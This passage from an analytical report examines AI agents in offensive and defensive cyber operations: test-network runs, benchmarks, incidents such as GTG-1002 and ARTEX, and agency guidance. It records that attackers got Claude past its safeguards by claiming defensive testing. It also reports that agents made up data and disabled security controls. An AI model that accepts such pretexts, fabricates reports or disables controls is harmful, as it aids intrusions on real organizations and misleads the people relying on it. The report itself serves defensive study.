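The perfect split between the two networks depends partly on how two runs were labeled. In one enterprise run the attacker took only two firewalls, and this was counted as a compromise. In one military run the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and this was counted as a defense. But the networks still differ greatly in machines lost, which averaged 7.2 on the enterprise network and 0.2 on the military one.

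### How much of the credit belongs to segmentation

The researchers tested the attacker 20 times but had only two networks, so they could compare network designs only once. Any other difference between the two networks could explain the result.

The enterprise and military networks had very different password security. Balassone and colleagues call the enterprise network flat, which normally means that it has no internal boundaries, but they describe it as having seven segments, one more than the military network. Its boundaries were weak because its firewalls and monitoring tools still had default passwords, and an intruder who can log in to a firewall can go wherever the firewall allows. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacker on this network with no defender, it moved from machine to machine using default or reused passwords and the administrators' own tools, without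 exploiting any software flaw. The military network's outward-facing servers had strong passwords and blocked repeated guesses. One attacker made more than 50,000 guesses there without finding a valid password.

The time limit also favored the military network. Without a defender, the attacker took over the enterprise network in 4 hours 11 minutes but needed about 48 hours, spread over several sessions, to take over the military one. In its first military session, which lasted about four hours, it took over only three firewalls. Even if the defender had done nothing, an attacker would probably have taken over the enterprise network in five and a half hours but only the edge of the military one. In one of the 20 runs, the military defender never noticed the attacker and still lost no machines.

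Balassone and colleagues argue that longer runs would have ended the same way, because the attackers had no new approaches left and were repeating the same scans. The runs without a defender give some reason for doubt. In one, the attacker spent ten hours on the military network confirming access it already had, and in the next it completed the attack. The decisive step in that campaign was using a shared administrator password to get into six machines it had been unable to reach.

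Some of the runs support segmentation more directly. One attacker on the military network found valid logins for email accounts, but a firewall stopped it from using them to get further. Another got partial control of a remote-access gateway and mapped about 40 machines through it, but could not break into any of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw something similar on a third network, which had 30 machines. Given an hour and no opponent, an attacker took the web servers and staff computers but none of the ten databases, which were in a separate part of the network. It never found the one route to them.

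Even if boundaries and strong passwords together only delay an attacker, lengthening the attack from four hours to 48 is valuable. In the earlier race model, it raises the chance of stopping the intruder from 0.15 to 0.67 for a team with a 24-hour containment time. But nobody can tell from these runs how much of the delay came from the boundaries. The researchers could have tested this with the same number of runs, 20, by building four versions of one network and running the attacker five times on each. The versions would cover every combination of with or without working boundaries and with or without preset passwords.

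Stronger attackers may get past the boundaries that stopped Claude Opus 4.6. It is much weaker than the models that beat Zero Energy, a network that also had a separate account directory for each of its parts.

### A gap in a real boundary

Simulated networks contain the weaknesses that their designers put there or overlooked. AISI also tried AI agents on a staging copy of a real system, its cloud platform for researchers. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (AISI, July 2026) describes the two-week trial. The copy was separate from the live platform and held no real data, but it had identical defenses.

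The agents started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a previously unknown mistake in how the platform isolated users from each other. It could chain five independent steps to move to other users' workloads and read their data without any action by the victims. The model's usage cost less than £150, and the whole trial less than £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it.

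A boundary therefore protects only as well as it is configured, and an agent can check the configuration far more thoroughly than most reviewers do. This helps the defender at least as much as the attacker, since AISI found the mistake first and fixed it. Of AISI's methods, pointing a model at the platform's source code was the easiest to start and produced the most alarming reports, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort real problems from false ones. Letting agents attack the running copy produced fewer but more reliable findings, because an agent that has read another user's file has shown that the flaw is real.

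In the same trial, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. Because the agents started with legitimate accounts, the monitoring had to detect unusual behavior rather than an unfamiliar user. AISI did not test whether a security team would have acted on the alerts before an agent reached the data.

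### Noticing an intruder who still has the password

In the enterprise runs, early detection helped little when the defender had not changed passwords. The defender that noticed its attacker fastest, after eight minutes, had left the preset passwords on its own security tools and lost all 12 machines. Another took two hours to notice its attacker but lost only three machines, having changed the passwords in the company's account directory before the attack began.

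Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had described the same problem in April, when they ran each of the two defender models once on the enterprise network. The table also includes the best run without a defender.

| Defender | Noticed the attacker after | Changed passwords | Time to takeover | Machines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | None | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
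| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | All those in the account directory | 12 h 9 min | 6 |

The alias2-mini defender blocked the suspicious addresses on two machines, but the attacker continued with passwords that still worked. Within two hours, the attacker had copied the passwords of every account in the company. In the fourth hour, the defender locked itself out of its own machine by turning off password logins before setting up a key.

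The Claude defender did much better, though it also made a serious mistake. It changed every password in the account directory but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, searched its records and found the defender's password-change commands, which included an administrator's new password. Because the monitoring system recorded these commands, leaving it unsecured in effect undid the password changes.

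These are single runs with two different models, so the exact times mean little, but the later 20 runs repeated the pattern. In eight of the ten runs on the enterprise network, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a program the defender used to inspect and control machines remotely, by logging in with its default password. Balassone and colleagues concluded that changing the default passwords on security tools was the most effective single action a defender took. This is hard to reconcile with their view that network layout alone decided the outcome. The password claim is better supported because it rests partly on comparisons within the same network.

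On the military network, detecting and blocking the attacker worked without changing any passwords. In the April run, the Claude defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes because the attacker's scans had set off more than 4,000 alerts. The defender then blocked the attacker's address on both organizations' firewalls and on three mail servers, and had contained the intrusion 48 minutes after it began. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed. Blocking the address was enough because the attacker never had a valid password.

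The race model assumes that containment works once the defender acts. If the attacker has a valid credential, though, ending its session only interrupts it. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same attacks against two versions of an automated defender. One followed fixed rules, and the other added a language model that kept a record of what the defender had already tried. When an attacker kept logging back in with a stolen credential, the version with fixed rules ended each new session in an endless loop. The version with the language model detected that its response had failed and restricted the credential itself.

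The attacker in that study didn't adapt to the defender, so one that did might have done better. Boboila and colleagues also describe a case that no automatic defender can safely contain on its own. The password of the main administrator account is often stored in scheduled tasks and service settings across a network, so changing it during an attack can break systems that nobody has listed. The defender can only restrict the account and call for a person. A firm that has already reduced the number of places where the password is stored can change it within minutes, so this kind of identity hygiene directly shortens containment time.

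### Noise, stealth and AI that reads logs

The attackers in these tests were easier to notice than a careful human intruder would be. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instructed their agent to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it still scanned ports and guessed passwords thousands of times. They conceded that their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attackers. In the 20 later runs, scanning and password guessing again exposed most attackers, and no agent hid its traffic or erased its tracks, even when imitating groups known for doing so.

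*StealthBench* (2026) scored agents on "safe success", which meant solving hacking tasks without giving themselves away, for example by exposing a stolen password or setting off a string of alerts. No model achieved this more than 54 percent of the time. GLM 5.2, the open model that solved the most tasks, behaved recklessly in 36 percent of cases and came third on safe success. The stealthiest model came last because it solved only 41 percent of the tasks.

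Skill and stealth therefore seem to be separate abilities, as Irregular's evasion tests also suggested. However, language models assigned the *StealthBench* scores by judging records of the agents' behavior, and real monitoring software might miss things those judges noticed. An agent can also be stealthy by accident. When it controls the defender's own management program, as in eight of the enterprise runs, its commands look like ordinary administration.

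Defenders also have to find the traces that a noisy agent leaves. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, by Jacobs, covers a test in which the security company Simbian asked 11 models to hunt for attacks in Windows logs. None passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found on average 46 percent of the evidence for each type of attacker activity, but only 25 percent for the collection of data before a theft. Several mid-priced models found about 2 percent, often because they stopped early, treating the search as complete. Simbian concluded that the software around the model matters more than the model, but it sells such software and so has an interest in that conclusion. The test dates from April 2026, several model releases ago. Finding 46 percent of the evidence may also be enough if a single piece can start an investigation.

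Boboila and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the surrounding software. When they gave language models raw logs, the best model processed them 3.7 times more slowly than they arrived, about 96% of alarms were false, and a year of operation would have cost $37 million. When ordinary software first reduced the logs to a short list of suspicious events, the annual cost fell about 18,000-fold, to roughly $2,000. Price is therefore no obstacle to AI detection for a firm that already collects and organizes its logs, but other firms would have to do that first.

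### Repairs on a running system

An AI defender can cause outages of its own. In one of the 20 runs, a defender caused five incidents by making overly aggressive changes. In another, the defender's script for securing Windows machines left a readable password in a temporary folder, where the attacker found it.

In the October 2025 contest run by Mayoral-Vilches and others, each of the 23 matches gave two teams identical vulnerable machines and 15 minutes. Each team had one AI agent to attack and one to defend. Defenders patched a flaw in 54.3 percent of the 46 team results but did so without an outage in only 23.9 percent. Attackers gained entry in 28.3 percent. If any patch counts as a successful defense, the defenders did better than the attackers, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the true rates were equal.

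The defenders' advantage disappeared when a successful defense also required keeping every service running, and their success rate fell further, to 15.2 percent, when they had to keep the other team out as well. Neither of these stricter rates differs reliably from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but the sample is too small to show that the two sides are equal. For the first of these rates, the true difference could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only three were decided by captured data. The other eight went to the team that had kept its services running longer, in line with Chismon's argument about live systems.

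The original comparison also made the defenders look more successful than they were, since fixing one flaw doesn't keep out an attacker who finds another. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that is now far behind the best, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes CyberArena, a newer contest in which 12 models played 466 matches. Each match had three 20-minute rounds. A third of the score depended on keeping services running, which an automatic checker tested by using them, and most tasks came from real, published flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all succeeded on 30 of the 40 tasks when nobody was defending. By the third round against opponents who patched, their success rates on those 30 tasks had fallen to 52, 37 and 35 percent, respectively.

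Patching probably accounts for much of that fall, because fixes stayed in place from one round to the next. But the attackers also had less time than before and had to defend their own services while attacking. The defenders' repairs were also unreliable. When an opponent broke into a service in one round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost it again in the next round 44 percent of the time, and the other models averaged 62 percent.

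Speed seems to have separated the best defenders from the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the other models took between 3.9 and 12.3. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol stole its opponent's data within a minute and patched its own service half a minute later. Its opponent, Claude Opus 4.8, had found the same flaw and two variants, but it combined all three fixes into one update and installed it only after 19 minutes, long after the data had been stolen. 机器之心 reports that Claude captured nothing in that match. Claude's fix was more complete, but it would have lost less by installing part of it at once.

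These agents wrote their own fixes and could restart a service at any time. Most firms wait for a vendor's update and then take weeks to install it. The contest therefore shows how much patching could achieve if an organization let agents repair its systems within minutes.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried several ways of placing defending agents on the 30-machine network. A defender on a single machine made almost no difference, because the attacker used identical flaws on neighboring machines. It captured 18 to 21 of the 30 targets, compared with 20 when there was no defender. A defender on every machine, or one with administrator access to all of them, reduced captures to zero for as little as $1.31. However, these defenders used firewall rules that made every server unreachable, so the company's customers could not have used the servers. The researchers count this as complete prevention,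 but a score like CyberArena's, which deducts points for lost service, would have rated it much lower.

On a smaller network of six machines, the same two arrangements stopped the attacker completely. A single defender on the main web server saved only two of the six targets, because the attacker got in through a second web server with the same flaw. The result depended on the weakest machine, as it did with patch times.

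### One set of controls, on and off

Most of these tests changed several things at once. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It tested whether agents could keep their access to a system they had already broken into, using the same 128 tasks once with the system's built-in security controls off and once with them on. With up to three tries at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 52 tasks (40.6 percent) with the controls off and 17 (13.3 percent) with them on.

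The controls included rules about which software a system will run and checks that its components carry a valid signature. These are better classed as hardening than as any of the four main controls, and they remove ways in instead of slowing the attacker down. The agents often treated a refusal by a security rule as an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes instead of trying another method. In some of the 17 successes, though, the agent disabled the control first.

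A better model might learn to recognize a refusal and go around it, which could shrink the benefit. The benefit would also shrink against an intruder with several ways to keep access to the same machine. If the intruder had five such methods, and each worked independently at the rates in this test, the chance that at least one would work would be 93 percent with the controls off and 51 percent with them on.

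## Reported attacks run by AI agents

Since late 2025, investigators have described several intrusions in which AI agents found and used weaknesses in real organizations. Unlike the weaknesses in researchers' test networks, these were not planned. The accounts vary a lot in detail because some investigators had the attackers' own files and others had only a short statement from the victim.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

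In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations around the world. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Paul Weiss, puts the number of targets at about 30, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. People chose the targets and got past Claude's safeguards by convincing it that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

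The work people still do limits how fast such a campaign can go. If an intrusion takes people 100 hours and an agent does 90 hours of that work almost instantly, the intrusion still takes ten hours. In the earlier race model, a team with a 24-hour containment time would stop the 100-hour intrusion with probability 0.81 and the ten-hour one with probability 0.29. If the agent took over only 80 hours, the probability would be 0.45. These figures treat Anthropic's percentage as a share of working time, which is only one way to read it.

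According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up data, which caused the attackers operational problems. Attackers who can't trust an agent's reports have to check them, so these errors add to the human share of the work.

According to IAPS, the campaign scaled up attacks on existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, mostly with tools that anyone could buy or download. This suggests that patching and identity hygiene would have helped, but it doesn't show how much each would have.

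Anthropic uncovered the campaign because the attackers used its service. No provider can see what attackers do with an open model they run on their own machines, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones.

### ARTEX and its copies

ARTEX, an open-source program, made this kind of attack available to people with far fewer resources than a state. It turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands that several agents carry out. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects one from an outside provider. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, said he made it for authorized security testing.

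The FBI described ARTEX in an alert on 13 November 2026, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI says the tool was released in July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. Attackers were using it by August, so the misuse began within weeks of release on either date. On 8 October the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and took the code down.

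ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed the code. Other people had already copied it, and modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition kept it available. By early November, the security company Censys had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. A later count, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites, found 8,427 panels in data from June to late November, 90 percent of which first appeared after the code was removed. Researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX, so neither figure is a count of attackers. The larger figure also adds up six months of sightings, so some of those panels may have been online only briefly.

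Analysts who examined attackers' ARTEX installations found mostly Chinese models, with DeepSeek's Flash models by far the most common. The FBI attributes their popularity to their abilities, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. So most of these attackers were not using the models that beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. Many succeeded anyway, which suggests that the weaknesses they found probably took little skill to exploit.

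People still choose the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup, which puts these attacks in the second degree of autonomy.

### South Korean financial firms

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that an attacker used ARTEX and several language models to break into South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked the campaign to servers the attacker controlled. The FBI estimates that the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

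A reporter asked Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do. "All of it," he replied (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, The Korea Herald). The attacker supplied the targets and the intention, and the agents found and exploited flaws in websites, including through SQL injection, which abuses the way a website passes requests to its database.

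The attacker got in through supporting systems that employees or loan brokers used, not through the core banking platforms. Meyers said firms that tested only their central systems had left these others exposed. Faster patching would often not fix this problem, because SQL injection flaws are common in websites that firms build themselves, and no vendor will publish fixes for those. A firm has to find these flaws itself, which it can't do on systems it doesn't test.

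Internal boundaries may have kept the core platforms safe. It is just as possible that the attacker never tried to reach them, because the side systems already held personal data worth stealing.

South Korean regulators have confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed data on roughly 100,000 people. Their total is larger than the FBI's even though it is older, so it probably includes incidents that nobody has linked to this attacker.

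Investigators know so much about the AI's role because the attacker carelessly left records of his sessions with AI tools on his own servers, where CrowdStrike recovered them. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reported that the sessions and servers also held personal details pointing to a possible suspect in Guangdong province. This evidence does not show whether any of the firms' own monitoring detected the agents during the attacks.

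### A failed password campaign and a supplier's credentials

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state failed with one method and succeeded with another within a few days. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since at least September.

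In the four days up to 14 October, its agents tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organizations. Microsoft saw more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and the campaign failed. That is about 460 tries per account, or fewer than five an hour on average, so a limit of ten guesses an hour per account might not have made much difference. If the tries were independent, 151,000 failures in a row imply that each try had less than about a one in 50,000 chance of working. Ordinary login controls stopped the campaign, but it isn't clear how much strong passwords, lockouts or MFA each contributed.

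The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' IT. Its Cloud Backup service had access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. The agents abused that access, and the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (each organization's separate area in Microsoft's cloud). In some tenants, the agents added their own credentials and changed privileged roles. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes the method as abuse of application credentials.

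Narrower permissions for the backup service would have limited the damage even after the supplier lost control of it. Microsoft's researchers noted that a third-party application with high privileges can give an intruder access well beyond the application's original purpose. The customers could not have prevented the intrusion by patching. MFA for their staff would not have helped either, because the sign-ins came from an application, which has no phone or hardware key.

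The 2,250 is a count of attempts. Microsoft did not say how many customers Storm-0940 compromised, and said that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone stole data. In a statement quoted by Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but the group still gained lasting privileged access at many organizations.

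ConnectWise shut down services on Saturday 17 October to contain the attack, two days after the group began targeting it. Customers went without those services until at least the following Wednesday, when the company began restoring them in phases.

The FBI's best-known figure probably comes from the same group. Its November alert says that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had reported the same thing about several Storm-0940 intrusions three weeks earlier. These are presumably the fastest cases, not typical ones. The figure isn't comparable with CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, which is measured from when the intruder gets in. If agents needed three hours on average to reach their goal, a team with a 24-hour containment time would stop them 11 percent of the time, and an automated response that took an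 hour would stop them 75 percent of the time.

### The European Commission

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed the incident on 19 November, after press reports (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not name the tool. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the incident response team for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX.

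The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so its response may have caused part of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand.

Detection and response may have worked in this case, with ten days of disruption for the personnel department. But the Commission has not said how the agents got in, how long they had been inside or what the attack was meant to achieve. Without those facts, nobody outside the investigation can tell which control failed or whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

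### Stolen keys in the cloud

Several other cases involve credentials that belong to programs instead of people. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal keys for AI models on a large scale. The groups used the stolen keys to run the model that searched for more keys. Because each attempt costs them almost nothing, nearly any victim is worth trying. Keys that expire after a few hours would make such an operation much harder to sustain.

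Attackers have also used copies of ARTEX. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported in November that attackers used a version called AntiFox to break into web servers, search for credentials, and map the victims' systems with stolen cloud credentials.

An intrusion using a different framework, CyberStrikeAI, left an unusually complete record. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* reconstructs it from Amazon's activity logs, which show eight identities in four cloud accounts over 16 days. The intruder sent 56 requests in 141 milliseconds in one burst, but the intrusion lasted slightly longer than the 14-day median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases. An agent can take each step quickly and still stay for weeks, so a slow defender has a better chance of catching it than the burst suggests, provided that somebody keeps and reads the logs.

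The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in cases the bureau has handled ("super intelligence" is its term for AI). The attackers chain several minor configuration mistakes together until they have administrative control, and they take over service accounts and access tokens instead of installing malware. Such mistakes rarely get urgent attention because each one looks harmless on its own. The attackers' servers also held replies from systems that had refused access and asked for a login, so at least some targets' access rules worked.

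### What the NCSC found in its cases

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC reports cases from many sectors and a marked rise since September. It found no new weaknesses, and it says the frameworks' tools give an attacker nothing that a typical one would not already have. It names five frameworks besides ARTEX and expects particular tools to come and go. It found that the agents work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Some of the incidents caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold for further work by agents or people, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

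The NCSC and Meyers seem to disagree about whether AI gives attackers new abilities because they have different attackers in mind. A professional group already had these tools and knew how to use them, so an agent mostly lets it do more work. The Korean attacker apparently lacked the skills altogether. Defenders face the same techniques in both cases, but more people can use them.

An agent's ability to search exhaustively may matter more than its speed. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected API (an interface through which programs exchange data), which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes. Suppose a firm has 400 services on the internet, and five are configured badly enough to let an intruder in. A person who checks 20 services at random has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, while an agent that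 checks all 400 is certain to. If the firm fixes four of the five, the person's chance drops to 5 percent, but the agent's is still 100 percent. Against an attacker that checks everything, most of the benefit comes from fixing the last one. Firms therefore gain more than before from a complete list of what they own, and less from improving the systems they already know about.

This also fits the Korean case, where the weak systems were those tested least. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding peripheral systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

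Because these agents try everything, they produce many failed requests, which makes them easy to notice. Incident responders at Arete have seen rapid account creation and repeated probing of APIs, and the FBI mentions bursts of traffic and new accounts created seconds apart. But a noisy attack can still succeed if nobody acts on the alerts in time, and the FBI warns that ARTEX's speed leaves little time for a coordinated response. The NCSC expects the agents to become less noisy once the makers of these frameworks care about stealth.

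### Counting the failed controls

The table lists the control that failed in each case, as far as the published accounts allow, and what stopped or revealed the attack.

| Case | Control that failed | What stopped or revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Patching and identity hygiene, in unknown proportions | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model |
| South Korean financial firms | Finding flaws in side systems | CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers |
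| Storm-0940's password guessing | None | The accounts' login controls |
| ConnectWise's customers | Identity hygiene: a supplier's application had broad permissions | ConnectWise shut down services |
| European Commission | Not disclosed | The Commission detected it and took services offline |
| Theft of AI keys | Identity hygiene: keys that agents could find and reuse | Amazon's researchers |
| AntiFox | Security of web servers, then identity hygiene | Security researchers |
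| CyberStrikeAI | Identity hygiene: eight cloud identities | Cloud activity logs |

Identity hygiene failed at least partly in five of the seven successful cases. Software flaws contributed to as many as three, but only the reports on GTG-1002 mention missing patches. The AntiFox attackers may have been among the groups Amazon observed, since the AntiFox and Amazon reports came out in the same week and both concern ARTEX and stolen credentials. If these are one case, the count for identity hygiene would be four of six.

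No account cites missing segmentation as a cause. This is only weak evidence in segmentation's favor, because most of these intrusions took place in cloud services, where permissions largely serve the purpose that internal network boundaries serve elsewhere. Detection is also hard to assess. Among the successful attacks, defenders are known to have limited the harm only in those on ConnectWise's customers and the Commission, in both cases by switching services off.

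### Why the count is weak evidence

Much of this evidence comes from cloud and identity companies. Microsoft sees logins, Amazon sees the use of keys, and Elastic worked from a cloud provider's logs, so they were best placed to find stolen and misused accounts. Mandiant's cloud cases were already skewed toward such accounts in 2025, before ARTEX existed. A list of mostly cloud intrusions would probably put identity first even if AI had changed nothing.

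Differences in how noisy attacks are can skew reports in a similar way. Suppose 100 attacks are noisy, 60 of them through accounts and 40 through software flaws, and 100 are quiet, 20 through accounts and 80 through flaws. If defenders notice 80 percent of the noisy attacks and 10 percent of the quiet ones, they will report 50 attacks through accounts and 40 through flaws, even though flaws were the more common route, by 120 to 80.

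The most detailed accounts also depend on attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike found the Korean attacker's session records. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes both sides of one intrusion because the operator's logs had leaked. Attackers who leave their own servers open are probably less skilled and may rely more on simple weaknesses.

Victims have disclosed little about these attacks. The Commission waited four weeks and then gave no cause, saying that publicizing defensive measures could weaken them. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents in its December announcement. Switzerland's national cyber agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, while CrowdStrike tied a single October campaign with ARTEX to more than 200 targeted organizations. McCarthy and Ramati, whose employer Wiz sells cloud security, described explosive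 growth in successful agentic attacks over the three weeks before 23 November. That growth may be real, but there is too little public data to calculate a rate.

The alerts are not independent either. The FBI's November alert draws on work by Microsoft and Censys, and news reports then repeat the FBI's alert, so five articles that give the three-hour figure count as one observation.

Investigators usually have to infer that an agent was involved. Speed alone shows only that a program sent the requests, since an ordinary script could also send 56 in 141 milliseconds. The FBI looks for behavior that a simple script would be less likely to show, such as changing a failed request and retrying within moments, or immediately using a newly found credential. It also looks for the word "artex" in the name a program gives when it connects, though an attacker can easily change that name.

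The security company Sophos (2026) could prove that one of its cases involved AI only because the attacker had left the attack framework on a device that Sophos could examine. In many incidents the victim's records contain no trace of AI, and the company thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any vendor can document. This is partly because ATT&CK, the standard catalog for describing attacks, has no category for an agent that runs a whole intrusion and decides what to do next. Anthropic was able to sort all 13,873 of its observations of malicious use into the catalog's categories, but an analyst who records an attack using only those categories leaves out the agent.

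People can also wrongly suspect AI agents of causing an incident. In mid-November, after a Microsoft Outlook outage, banking problems at JPMorgan Chase and a nationwide halt to US flights, an FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be involved (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

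## What security agencies tell defenders to do first

Victims have disclosed little about attacks by AI agents, but government security agencies see cases that never become public. Since June 2026, several agencies have advised defenders on such attacks. None has measured how much each control helps, so their advice is expert judgment. It is most useful where it has changed or where the agencies disagree.

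### Five lists

The first list came out before ARTEX. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of six Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave company leaders five numbered actions, which they described as urgent but not new. In October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) listed eight measures in response to the Storm-0940 campaign. CISA published its alert on 30 November. The next day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), prompted by the Zero Energy result, and KBY Technologies set out the NCSC's priorities in order. The FBI issued *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) on 5 December.

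| Control | Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, October | CISA, November | NCSC, December | FBI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing exposure | First on the list | Remove services no longer needed | First on the list | First on the list | First of the immediate actions |
| Patching | Faster, especially for slow-to-update operational systems | Internet-facing systems "promptly" | Promptly, riskiest flaws first | Within hours for internet-facing systems | Fix weaknesses on the way to critical systems first |
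| Identity hygiene | Strong login checks, regular reviews of permissions | First on the list: phishing-resistant MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA, minimum permissions | Passkeys, or MFA where passkeys won't work | Short-lived credentials for programs |
| Segmentation | Isolate systems that need no outside connection | Separate important systems | Boundaries inside the network | Be able to isolate exposed systems | Keep management tools on trusted networks |
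| Detection | Use AI to spot unusual behavior | Watch for odd sign-ins and new credentials | Protected central logs, alerts for bursts of activity | Monitor exposed systems continuously | Watch for bursts of traffic and rapid account creation |
| Response | Fast containment and recovery | Practice for incidents lasting hours, not days | Approve and test containment steps in advance | Rehearse, and test backups | Contain automatically, review afterwards |

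Canada's list is the only one that doesn't put reducing exposure at or near the top. Canada may have put MFA first because Storm-0940's agents had guessed passwords and abused a supplier's access.

Under the earlier exposure-window formula, a firm that patches in 43 days and faces attackers who strike a week before a fix is released would have a 56 percent chance of having an open flaw on a given day. Taking four-fifths of its exposed software off the internet would reduce that chance to 15 percent, as would cutting its patch latency to three days. Few firms could remove that much software, but they have to remove a system only once, whereas they have to patch the ones they keep for as long as they run them.

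The NCSC suggests moving many systems behind identity management or a corporate VPN. This replaces many exposed systems with one gateway, but the insurance claims showed how often intruders get in through gateways. The move is worthwhile only if the firm can patch the gateway very quickly or rents the service from a provider that can.

Only the NCSC asks for patching "within hours (rather than days)". CISA refers readers to its June directive. The directive's three-day deadline binds only federal agencies, but CISA "strongly encourages all partners" to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval program for cloud services, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

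In the model, shortening the patch deadline from three days to a few hours helps little against an attacker who needs a day, because a firm that patches within three days already has only a 3 percent chance of an open flaw. The stricter deadline matters for flaws that attackers can exploit within hours of the fix. Most organizations are far from meeting either deadline, and for them switching a system off may be more realistic. The Canadian government said on 30 November that it might take some public web pages and services offline while it applied patches (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world*).

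### What moved up since 2022

CISA's *Shields Up* advice of February 2022 predates autonomous attackers and is the closest baseline for the agency's alert. CISA issued it when officials feared Russian cyberattacks over Ukraine. Both documents start with preventive measures, then cover detection and response. The table gives the preventive measures in the order CISA listed them.

| Place | February 2022 (history) | November 2026 |
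|---|---|---|
| 1 | MFA for remote and administrator access | Limit what the internet can reach |
| 2 | Update software, known exploited flaws first | Update software, riskiest flaws first |
| 3 | Close unneeded ports and protocols | Phishing-resistant MFA |
| 4 | Secure cloud services | Minimum permissions |
| 5 | Sign up for vulnerability scans | Segment networks |

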